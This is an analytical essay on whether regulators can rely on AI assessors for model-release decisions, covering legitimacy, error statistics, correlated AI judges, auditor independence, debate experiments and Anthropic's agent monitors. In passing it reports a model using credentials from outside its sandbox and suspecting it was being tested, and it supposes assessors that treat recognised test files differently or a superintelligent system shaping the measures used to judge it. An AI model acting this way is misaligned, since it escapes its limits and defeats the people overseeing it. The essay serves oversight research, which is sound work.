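An opinion can therefore be too weak to overrule the assessor and still change the decision. This supports Lange's view for officials who know something. But the regulator's officials cannot follow the file, so their opinion of it is no more reliable than the coin toss in the top row. They would reach the same decision whether they weighed the report against their own reading of the file or let the report replace that reading.

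The officials may still have evidence from outside the file, which they can use without understanding any of the transcripts. If half of all similar models had turned out to be dangerous, instead of a fifth, the same favourable report would leave a 10% probability of danger. An employee of the developer might say that the company left its worst tests out of the file. A second assessor, equally accurate and independent of the first, might give an unfavourable report, which would cancel the favourable one and return the probability to the original 20%.

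A regulator that wants to weigh an AI assessor's report against other evidence needs a full record of the information the assessor received. If the assessor already had the employee's complaint, officials who lower their confidence again because of the complaint are counting it twice. They would also be double-counting if they adjusted for the share of similar models that turned out to be dangerous when the assessor's estimate already allows for it.

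Lange also hopes that weighing AI output will keep human experts in practice, because they will have to watch for exceptions. That is more likely to work for a radiologist than for an official who could never interpret the evidence, so the regulator would have to employ some people who can. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. He thinks the closest are tools such as narrow medical-imaging systems that have undergone rigorous clinical validation and that clinicians can second-guess.

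### Who owes the explanation?

Even a system whose reports deserve great weight may cause political trouble if nobody can understand it. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Danaher worries about opacity, meaning that the basis for a decision may be beyond human understanding. This concerns him more than the secret collection of data, which people often worry about.

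Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures. If only outcomes mattered, a court could legitimately treat a witness cruelly whenever this made its verdict more accurate, and if only procedures mattered, a process that respected everyone but predictably led to disaster would be acceptable. He then adapts the argument for epistocracy to algorithms. Anyone who cares about good outcomes has a reason to favour whatever is best at finding them, and that may be an algorithm. But people cannot participate meaningfully in decisions they do not understand, so the procedure gets worse as the outcomes improve. He thinks it would be morally undesirable to resist algorithms altogether, but doubts that people can find a satisfactory way to live with them.

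The threat remains even if a person has the last word. Danaher notes that people who supervise an uninterpretable system may be unable to second-guess it. His argument therefore also applies to an AI assessor that legally only advises officials, if its advice is all they have.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. But algorithms do not seem to bear those duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need a new argument.

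The example of a police dog shows how much this reply achieves. A dog that barks at a traveller's suitcase has no duty to explain itself, and it would be odd to call the bark illegitimate. But the officer who opens the suitcase has to justify relying on the dog. If the dog barks at random, the traveller has a complaint against the officer and against whoever certified the dog.

The same reasoning applies to the people behind an AI assessor. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the users of automated decision systems, and the specialists and firms that design and deploy those systems, all exercise power over the people affected and must meet the requirements of legitimacy. In the regulator's case, this would include the officials who act on the report and the company that trained the assessor. Cofone similarly argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*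 that agencies using AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though AI sometimes makes this harder.

Officials can partly fulfil this duty. They can explain why they chose the assessor, how often it errs and who set the limit on acceptable risk. But if a developer asks why they refused its model, "the assessor put the risk at 6%" gives it nothing to dispute. An official who cannot give a better answer because the system is opaque still has the duty, and she chose a method that left her unable to carry it out. If the decision requires specific reasons and the assessor cannot supply reliable ones, she should use it only to prompt an investigation by people who can.

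The kind of explanation also matters. Governments might publish how a system works, or tell each person what change would have altered the result. *Beyond transparency* argues that both approaches promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence. It favours explanations that help the public examine the power behind a system and assign responsibility for it. This suggests that answering Lazar's question about small changes in the input is not enough. A developer may learn that its application would have been approved with two fewer sandbox escapes, without learning who chose the cut-off.

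### When the assessor outgrows its overseers

So far, the remedy for a machine's shortcomings has been to make people responsible for it, which works only if those people can tell when something has gone wrong. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, a similarity he calls cognitive comparability. Without it, citizens could not follow a government's reasons, recognize when its interference is arbitrary, or judge its record.

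Central banks show how oversight can work when experts know moderately more than the people overseeing them. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and have them replaced. These checks are also fairly independent of each other, so if a bank explains itself badly, its leaders may still have to answer to a committee.

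Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with a limited mandate, a human override and periodic votes on whether to keep it. He assumes that it tries to carry out its mandate, but argues that citizens still could not follow its reasons or effectively contest its decisions. They would also find it difficult to judge the system by results, because its actions would change the world so much that people could hardly tell what would have happened without them, and because it could anticipate and shape the measures they used. All these checks would weaken together because each depends on people's ability to evaluate the system.

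Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator has three checks, each of which misses a bad AI assessor 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, a bad assessor gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. If all three depend on whether the same officials can understand the same report, the figure could be as high as 20%.

Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. He calls a difference in capability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough to keep the checks working, so the checks are bound to fail beyond that point. He does answer another charge of circularity, that standards taken from democratic theory were certain to reject a superintelligent ruler. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. His more important claim is that one human ability supports several checks that seem separate, and this claim does not depend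 on the definition.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque because people lack the tools to inspect it from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. He considers only the second kind a structural problem for legitimacy. A narrow AI assessor, which only reads test results and estimates risk, may use computations too complex for anyone to follow, but the grounds for its conclusions need not be too complex. If it reports that a model took a password from outside the sandbox in transcript 412, a person can check the transcript, and a critic can use it to dispute the claim. Rost's arguments about public reasons and contestation therefore apply only to a more capable assessor, whose grounds are also beyond human understanding.

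His worry about track records could apply well before superintelligence. An assessor could distort its own record by recognizing files with planted faults as tests and treating them differently from real files. Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected that it was being tested. It was the assessed system in that case, but an assessor built from a similar model might have the same ability. Testers would need to make the files with planted faults look real and compare the assessor's behaviour on both kinds.

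A system would need far more capability than a narrow assessor has to evade sanctions. Officials can stop sending files to a narrow assessor, and it can't prevent this, though they may lack a replacement. But a system only has to do its job well, as Landru did in Slater's story, to raise Rost's concern that its mandate will keep growing.

A narrow assessor may also become harder to check as the systems it assesses improve. If a model's transcripts contain mathematics or computer code that no available specialist can judge, opening transcript 412 will not settle whether the assessor is right about it. Rost suggests having several AI systems check each other, and limiting their authority to matters where people can judge the outcomes. Using several systems brings back the problem of shared errors. Limiting their authority is easier to put into practice. The regulator could have specialists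 recheck a random sample of the assessor's specific claims in every file, and stop treating its reports as decisive once the specialists could no longer tell which claims were true.

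## Measurements of AI judges: accuracy, independence and argument

Specialists build an AI assessor's track record by rechecking its claims, and they need to know how many cases are enough. They also need ground truth, a correct answer to compare with each verdict. Planted faults provide this, but most real files lack it. Researchers have therefore tested AI systems mainly on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions and short coding problems. They usually call a language model that grades other models' answers an AI judge.

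### How many cases make a track record

Suppose that an AI assessor examines n models known to be dangerous and catches all of them. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a perfect run is (1 − m)^n. Testers commonly rule out any miss rate that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − m)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small m:

m ≈ 3 / n

If an AI assessor catches all 100 dangerous models in a test, the testers can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous models with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss.

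The miss rate officials can accept depends on how bad they think each kind of mistake is. On the regulator's invented figures, a fifth of models are dangerous and the assessor clears 90% of safe ones. After a favourable report, the odds that a model is dangerous are therefore 0.2 × m to 0.72, where m is the miss rate. Officials who think a dangerous release is fifty times as bad as a needless refusal want those odds below 1 to 50, so they need a miss rate below 7.2%. The assessor would establish this by catching every dangerous model in a test of 41. If officials thought a dangerous release was a thousand times as bad, they would need a miss rate below 0.36%, and the assessor would have to catch all 831 dangerous models in a test.

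This arithmetic assumes the test cases are independent and resemble the models the assessor will later assess. Testers who made 3,000 files by varying thirty basic faults would have closer to thirty independent cases. Models may also behave differently under test than in use, which weakens any record based on tests.

### Why a weaker judge saves so little work

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers may let another model supply the correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports how often AI judges agreed with reference scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39, so most of the agreement was between one model and another.

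A better approach uses a few expert labels to correct many AI verdicts. Suppose an AI judge rates 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 90% of them. Experts check another 200 answers that the judge has also rated. The experts accept 87% of these and the judge accepts 92%, so the judge seems five points too lenient, and the corrected estimate is 85%. This method is right on average however biased the judge is. But the estimate of the bias comes from only 200 answers, so having the judge rate another million would not make it more precise.

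Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much expert labour such corrections can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The judge can make each expert label go further by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

and no other unbiased method that samples answers uniformly and treats the judge as a black box can do better. They then proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model's answers are, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The factor is therefore at most two.

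Even a good judge runs into this limit. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge rejects every wrong answer but also an equal number of right ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, and ρ² is 0.44, which gives a factor of 1.8. Experts would still have to label 556 answers instead of 1,000. For the same reason, a judge that approves nearly everything can agree with the experts most of the time and still be of little use.

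A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would. The best model also correctly answers the most questions that the judge gets wrong, so it disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts on a multiple-choice benchmark and on comparisons of chatbot answers. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Their limit also may not apply to tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be right more often than the model it judges.

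Safety tests may not offer that escape, even if the transcripts are easy to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios and avoided doing so in 96.9%. The theorem would therefore apply to a judge that classified 96% of the transcripts correctly, because the judge would be less accurate than the model. If a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, an extension of the theorem limits the factor by which it can reduce the experts' work to 2/ε. A judge therefore has to be more accurate to save much work when models behave better. To cut the experts' work to a tenth in this case, it would have to misclassify no more than about 0.6% of the transcripts.

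### When the answer key is wrong

Human labels also contain mistakes. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, to measure how well models write code. A model passes a problem if its solution passes tests that the model has not seen. Three software engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, they found faults in the tests or the description that made a correct solution extremely difficult or impossible. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned. The audit covered only problems that a strong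 model often failed, which are the most likely to be faulty, but the roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the reference solutions or problem descriptions, evidently because it had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are also broken. AI agents and human engineers each reviewed 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, while the engineers identified 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the agents found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. A regulator should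 worry most about this kind of fault, because it makes failures look like successes. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so both counts may be too low.

If one label in a hundred were wrong, it would matter little to officials who need a miss rate below 7%, but it would invalidate a test meant to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Thirty of the 3,000 models labelled dangerous would be harmless. A perfect assessor would appear to have missed all thirty, and an assessor that shared the labellers' mistakes would score better.

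Mathematicians can avoid these problems. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language, as Anthropic says its models did for Fermat's Last Theorem, a fairly small program can check that each step follows from the rules. The track record of whoever wrote the proof no longer matters, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. No program can check in this way that a model will do no serious harm after its release, because that depends on what people will do with it. Only parts of a safety file can almost be checked this way, such as the claim that a password in transcript 412 came from outside the sandbox.

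### Nine judges and about two votes

A regulator that doubts one AI assessor might hope to be more certain by consulting a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

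To work out what such a panel is worth, suppose that each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Some smaller number of fully independent judges, n_eff, would have an average error with the same variance, σ² / n_eff. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of effective votes:

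n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine judges gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. On two other sets of sentences, the majority did worse than the best judge, though a regulator would need an answer key to know which judge was best.

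Using judges from different companies helped very little. The two most similar judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, while two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly improved the results.

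Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This probably overstates the humans' advantage. Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten of the hundred available labels for each pair, which treats the people as interchangeable and hides any habits that particular people share. The correct answers also came from the same hundred people. When they split almost evenly over an ambiguous pair and all nine models chose the less popular answer, all nine counted as wrong, though it isn't obvious that they were. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

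The correlation also determines how often two assessors miss the same danger. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard formula to an AI system and its auditor, and it works equally well for two assessors A and B:

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + r √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

If two assessors each miss 10% of dangerous models, 1% of dangerous models get past both when their errors are independent, and 5.5% do when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The table applies this to the regulator's example, in which two assessors, each right nine times in ten, have both reported that a model is safe. Its figures depend on the assumption that the assessors' errors are equally correlated on safe and dangerous models.

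| Correlation of errors | Dangerous models that both miss | Probability of danger after two favourable reports | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% | Release |
| 0.391 (Kohli's average) | 4.5% | 1.3% | Release |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.6% | Release |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 2.3% | Refuse |
| 1 | 10% | 2.7% | Refuse |

The decision changes at a correlation of about 0.66, so a second assessor would still be worth consulting if it were as similar to the first as Kohli's judges typically were to each other. Waste comes from giving the fifth or ninth favourable report as much weight as the second.

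### Judges that resemble what they judge

An assessor's errors may also resemble those of the system it assesses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. The multiple-choice answers showed which questions each model got right. Nine AI judges then marked the free-text answers using only their own knowledge.

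The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how much more often the models agreed than they would by chance. In its simplest form, the score is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two models are each right 90% of the time, they would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually are on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The version in the study also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

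Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% to the smaller model's 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Because the similar models might also have been more accurate, the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking then fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

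This bias can arise without favouritism, because a judge that has learned a wrong answer will mark it as correct, and similar models give that wrong answer more often. If an assessor and an assessed system had both learned to treat the use of stray passwords as ordinary troubleshooting, the assessor would probably overlook the transcripts that should worry the regulator. Rules that stop a company's models from judging its own products would not prevent this, because models from different companies can also be very similar. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

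### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate axes.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology it shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system, which wrote its own account |
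| 1 | A second team in the same organization | Another version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | The operator or provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited party pays | Another company's model and tools | Only a provider that fabricated records before signing them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI components | Only someone who broke the secure hardware that produced the records |

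The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In the regulator's example, the audit could get a 3 for control if the law had the regulator appoint and pay for the assessor. But if the assessor ran on the developer's model and tools, the audit would get a 0 for shared technology and therefore a 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend this strict rule by pointing out that someone who wants an undeserved favourable report can attack whichever axis is weakest.

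They also calculated how well different audits would work under their model. An outside firm that used the audited system's own model family did worst in one fault class, where it found and reported 8.9% of the faults that the system had missed. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records found and reported 51.6%. These figures come from values that they chose, including how likely each kind of auditor is to report what it finds, not from real audits. The figures still show how a rule based only on who employs the auditor could favor the worse audit.

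A single grade loses a lot of information. Audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from 0% to 51.6% in the same calculations, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. The grades also don't show whether the evidence is complete. A developer could submit tamper-proof transcripts but leave out its worst tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask that each important record state what it covers and what it leaves out. They would also require a named person with the authority to withhold approval to sign the audit's conclusion.

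Under the same model, up to 46% of a judge's misses in a panel like Kohli's could have a cause shared with the other judges. A safety standard for electronic systems expects between 0.5% and 5% when engineers build backup systems to different designs. The gap is large, but the comparison is only suggestive because judging pairs of sentences is very different from auditing.

### Does a good argument reveal the truth?

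Goldman thought that a novice might learn which of two experts to trust by watching them debate, and Levy replied that a skilled advocate can beat a better scientist. Researchers have tested a version of this disagreement in experiments where two language models argue for different answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% after a debate and 48% without help. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This counts against Levy, at least where one side is defending a plain falsehood about a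 text.

The advantage is less clear for other kinds of question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker models as judges throughout. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also improved on the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. A debate over whether a model took a password in transcript 412 would resemble the questions about a text, because each side could quote the transcript, while a debate over whether a complicated proof of safety is sound would be more like the questions where everyone had the same information.

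Outside such debates, people seem to be poor at telling whether a persuasive AI system is accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss political issues by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the debaters were coached with the AI system that had beaten them.

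The AI systems' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and about 37 without them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

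These results do not contradict the debate experiments, because the persuasion experiments had no opponent to point out false claims and concerned disputed policies, for which there is no answer key. Without an answer key, they cannot show whether the AI systems moved people towards better or worse opinions. But an official who reads an AI assessor's report is in much the same position as the people in those conversations, because she receives a long, fluent case from one side, with more claims than she has time to check.

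A regulator could better match the conditions of the debate experiments by commissioning a second system to argue against the report and requiring both systems to quote evidence that a specialist can look up. A page limit alone would probably make a report less persuasive, but it would not make it more accurate. Officials also could not simply wait for the report's effect to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a regulator would usually have made its decision by then.

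### From laboratory tasks to release decisions

A judge in these experiments marks thousands of separate items, so a few mistakes hardly change its score. An assessor reaches one verdict from a whole file, and a single transcript it misreads may contain the only sign of danger. Unlike a set of exam questions, the file also comes from a developer who wants to pass and can choose what to submit and how to write it.

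Real releases will provide evidence of an assessor's accuracy only slowly. If a regulator considered twenty models a year and a fifth of them were dangerous, it would need 750 years to see the 3,000 dangerous models required to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Most of an assessor's record will therefore have to come from artificial cases.

In a more realistic experiment, researchers would use complete files, some with planted faults, and pay a team to write the most convincing case it could for approving each model. Some officials would decide with the assessor's report and others without it, and the researchers would count how many dangerous models each group released and how many safe ones it refused. This would test whether deferring to the assessor improved the officials' decisions, which the assessor's accuracy alone cannot establish.

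## How AI assessors are used and disclosed today

Developers have begun to rely on AI assessors before experiments have tested them on complete safety files. Some assessors grade test results before a release. For example, a judge model scored transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that Mythos suspected it was being tested. Other assessors monitor AI agents working inside a company or help people look for faults in a product. An outsider applying the publicity condition to any of these assessors would need to know which model made the judgment, what instructions it had, how often it errs, and how often people checked or overruled it.

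### Claude rates Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published a figure, produced by its own models, for the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". It rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of several that would let the public and governments follow what happens inside AI companies.

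IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks. A separate Claude model then rated them on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works alone).

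The definitions of the levels are public. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction with a person supervising. The published figure for AL4 depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between the two. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3. If a slightly more generous rater had moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the AL4 figure would have been about 32%.

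Neither of these press accounts specifies which version of Claude made the ratings, what instructions it received, or how often people who knew the work agreed with its ratings. The direction of any bias is also hard to guess. The rater might credit Claude with work that people had steered, or miss Claude's help where it left no trace in the records. Anthropic's interests are mixed too, because a high figure may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

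According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor figures like the 26%, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could rate a random sample of tasks by hand. If every task counted equally, a sample of 200 would estimate the share to within about six percentage points, enough to expose a large bias.

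### Watching 30,000 agents

Anthropic also uses automated monitors to judge whether its AI agents are behaving safely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Mint reports that this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews the agents' past actions. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to people.

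People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be a sensible use of their time, but 50 alarming cases cannot show how often the monitors miss something. A low rate of blocked actions doesn't show it either, because the rate would be low whether the agents behaved well or the monitors missed a lot.

To estimate how many bad transcripts the system misses, people would have to read some that it did not flag. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in 1,000, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, nearly all of them unflagged. If staff read 3,000 unflagged transcripts at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 was bad. Even at the lower total, almost 50,000 bad transcripts a week could still go unflagged. Anthropic could learn more by planting transcripts of known misconduct among the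 real ones. It could then publish the share that its monitors caught, without revealing how they work.

### Seventy-one students and a Detector

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* gives a much fuller record of an AI assessor in use. The researchers asked 71 students at an American university to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half had the agents first. One agent suggested questions that might cause the assistant to fail. A second, the Detector, read the finished conversation and named any failure it found. The third drafted a report. The students could change or reject anything the agents produced.

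With the agents' help, the students' average success rate in provoking a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although 35 of them never succeeded in either session. They also tried more kinds of attack, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. But the students decided what counted as a success, so the Detector may have changed their standards as well as their skill. They rated 43% of the attempts as high or critical severity when they had the agents and 14% when they did not. Experts who didn't know which conversations involved the agents could have distinguished better attacks from harsher marking, but the study did not use any.

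The students rarely overruled the Detector. It reported a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the students chose the same category in 264 of these and the same severity rating in 222. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. One student said that with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

A 96% match could mean that the Detector was usually right, or that the students accepted its verdicts uncritically. Some students complained that it flagged harmless behaviour, and the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes. A success meant provoking the failure a student was aiming for, so this number need not match the Detector's, but the gap is large. The researchers could test which explanation is correct by giving students some deliberately wrong flags and counting how many they reject.

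Outsiders can raise these doubts because the researchers published the Detector's prompts word for word and named its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Naming the model also revealed a weakness in the design. The shopping assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 too, so the Detector may have missed the same problems the assistant did.

The researchers then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in e-commerce and showed them the students' results. They wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, and one worried that the agents tend to suggest similar attacks. Another, speaking about red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), said that "our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

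Four interviews cannot show what the whole profession thinks, but the practitioners' concern is justified. If an audit finds fewer failures after an update, the product may have improved, or somebody may have changed the Detector. The same concern applies to Anthropic's figure of 26%. If the company had used different versions of Claude to rate the work from February and August, some of the rise could have come from the change of rater.

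### What an assessor's instructions can hide

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) compares AI evaluations to military wargames, in which an adjudicator decides what each side's moves achieve and so has more influence than any player. In an AI evaluation, the judge model and whoever writes its marking instructions have this influence, but evaluators do not report either as a source of variation in the scores. The paper recommends that evaluators report how much of the variation comes from the judge, open the record of its judgments to audit, and describe its harness, the software that gives the judge its material and collects its answers.

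Such choices can greatly change a result. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) studied automated graders on 153 data-analysis problems that an AI system had attempted. The system often failed to give an answer that the graders could mark. When the researchers added automatic prompts asking for one, the pass rate rose from 16% to 46%, apparently because the prompts showed the system how to present its answer. A regulator who saw only one of these rates could not tell how much it depended on the set-up.

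Zheng and Hsu also published the kind of error rates officials need. Their language-model grader accepted 97% of the answers that people judged correct and made no false acceptances in 70 cases. Because Zheng and Hsu reported the number of cases, readers can work out that this result shows with 95% confidence only that the false acceptance rate is below about 4%.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) makes similar checks on evidence for the European Union's code of practice on AI models. It names its judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compares their scores with those of two people who scored a random sample blind. The models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But Claude refused to score 12 of the responses, which lowered its agreement with the people. A safety evaluator should always publish such refusals,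 since a model may well refuse the most dangerous material. Readers can also adjust how much a model's capability counts towards its overall score, which makes at least one value choice explicit.

Outsiders need to see an AI judge's instructions even when they know its agreement rate. *Thumb on the scale* warns that if evaluators tune the instructions to increase agreement, the judge may miss conduct the instructions don't mention, such as a deceptive shortcut. Human markers following the same instructions would miss it too. An outsider could notice the omission only by reading the instructions.

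### Reasons for secrecy

There is a good reason to keep some of this secret, at least for a while. A developer with a copy of the regulator's AI assessor could practise on it. Suppose the assessor wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models, and the developer rewrites its safety file 20 times. If each version had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get a favourable report is:

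1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The regulator would see only the version that worked. Versions of the same file would probably tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but the developer could also learn from each failure. If the assessor is a commercial model, the developer may need only its name to build a rough copy, and the instructions would make the copy better.

The regulator could withhold both until it had made its decision, and then change the instructions before the next case. Citizens could still examine how it had decided, and a developer whose model it refused would learn the details in time to object. The regulator could publish the assessor's error rates from the start, because they would hardly help anyone cheat.

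Security and trade secrets are mostly reasons to withhold evidence such as transcripts, which may contain a working cyberattack, and not figures such as the grader's error rate. ETV Bharat reported that McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details were commercially sensitive and partly because they could help other developers go faster. The public has an interest in not speeding up those developers, but it has much less reason to accept secrecy that protects a company's lead over its rivals. One redaction can serve both purposes, and only someone who has seen the evidence can judge whether the public's interest alone would have justified it.

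### Disclosure to a qualified body

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing information cannot by itself give people well-founded trust in the most advanced AI systems, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. They want independent auditors to examine this material and publish their conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one.

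In its study of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than a report that leaves out evidence without saying so. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another qualified group might reach a different conclusion from evidence that ambiguous, so the public would be better served if at least two groups had access to it.

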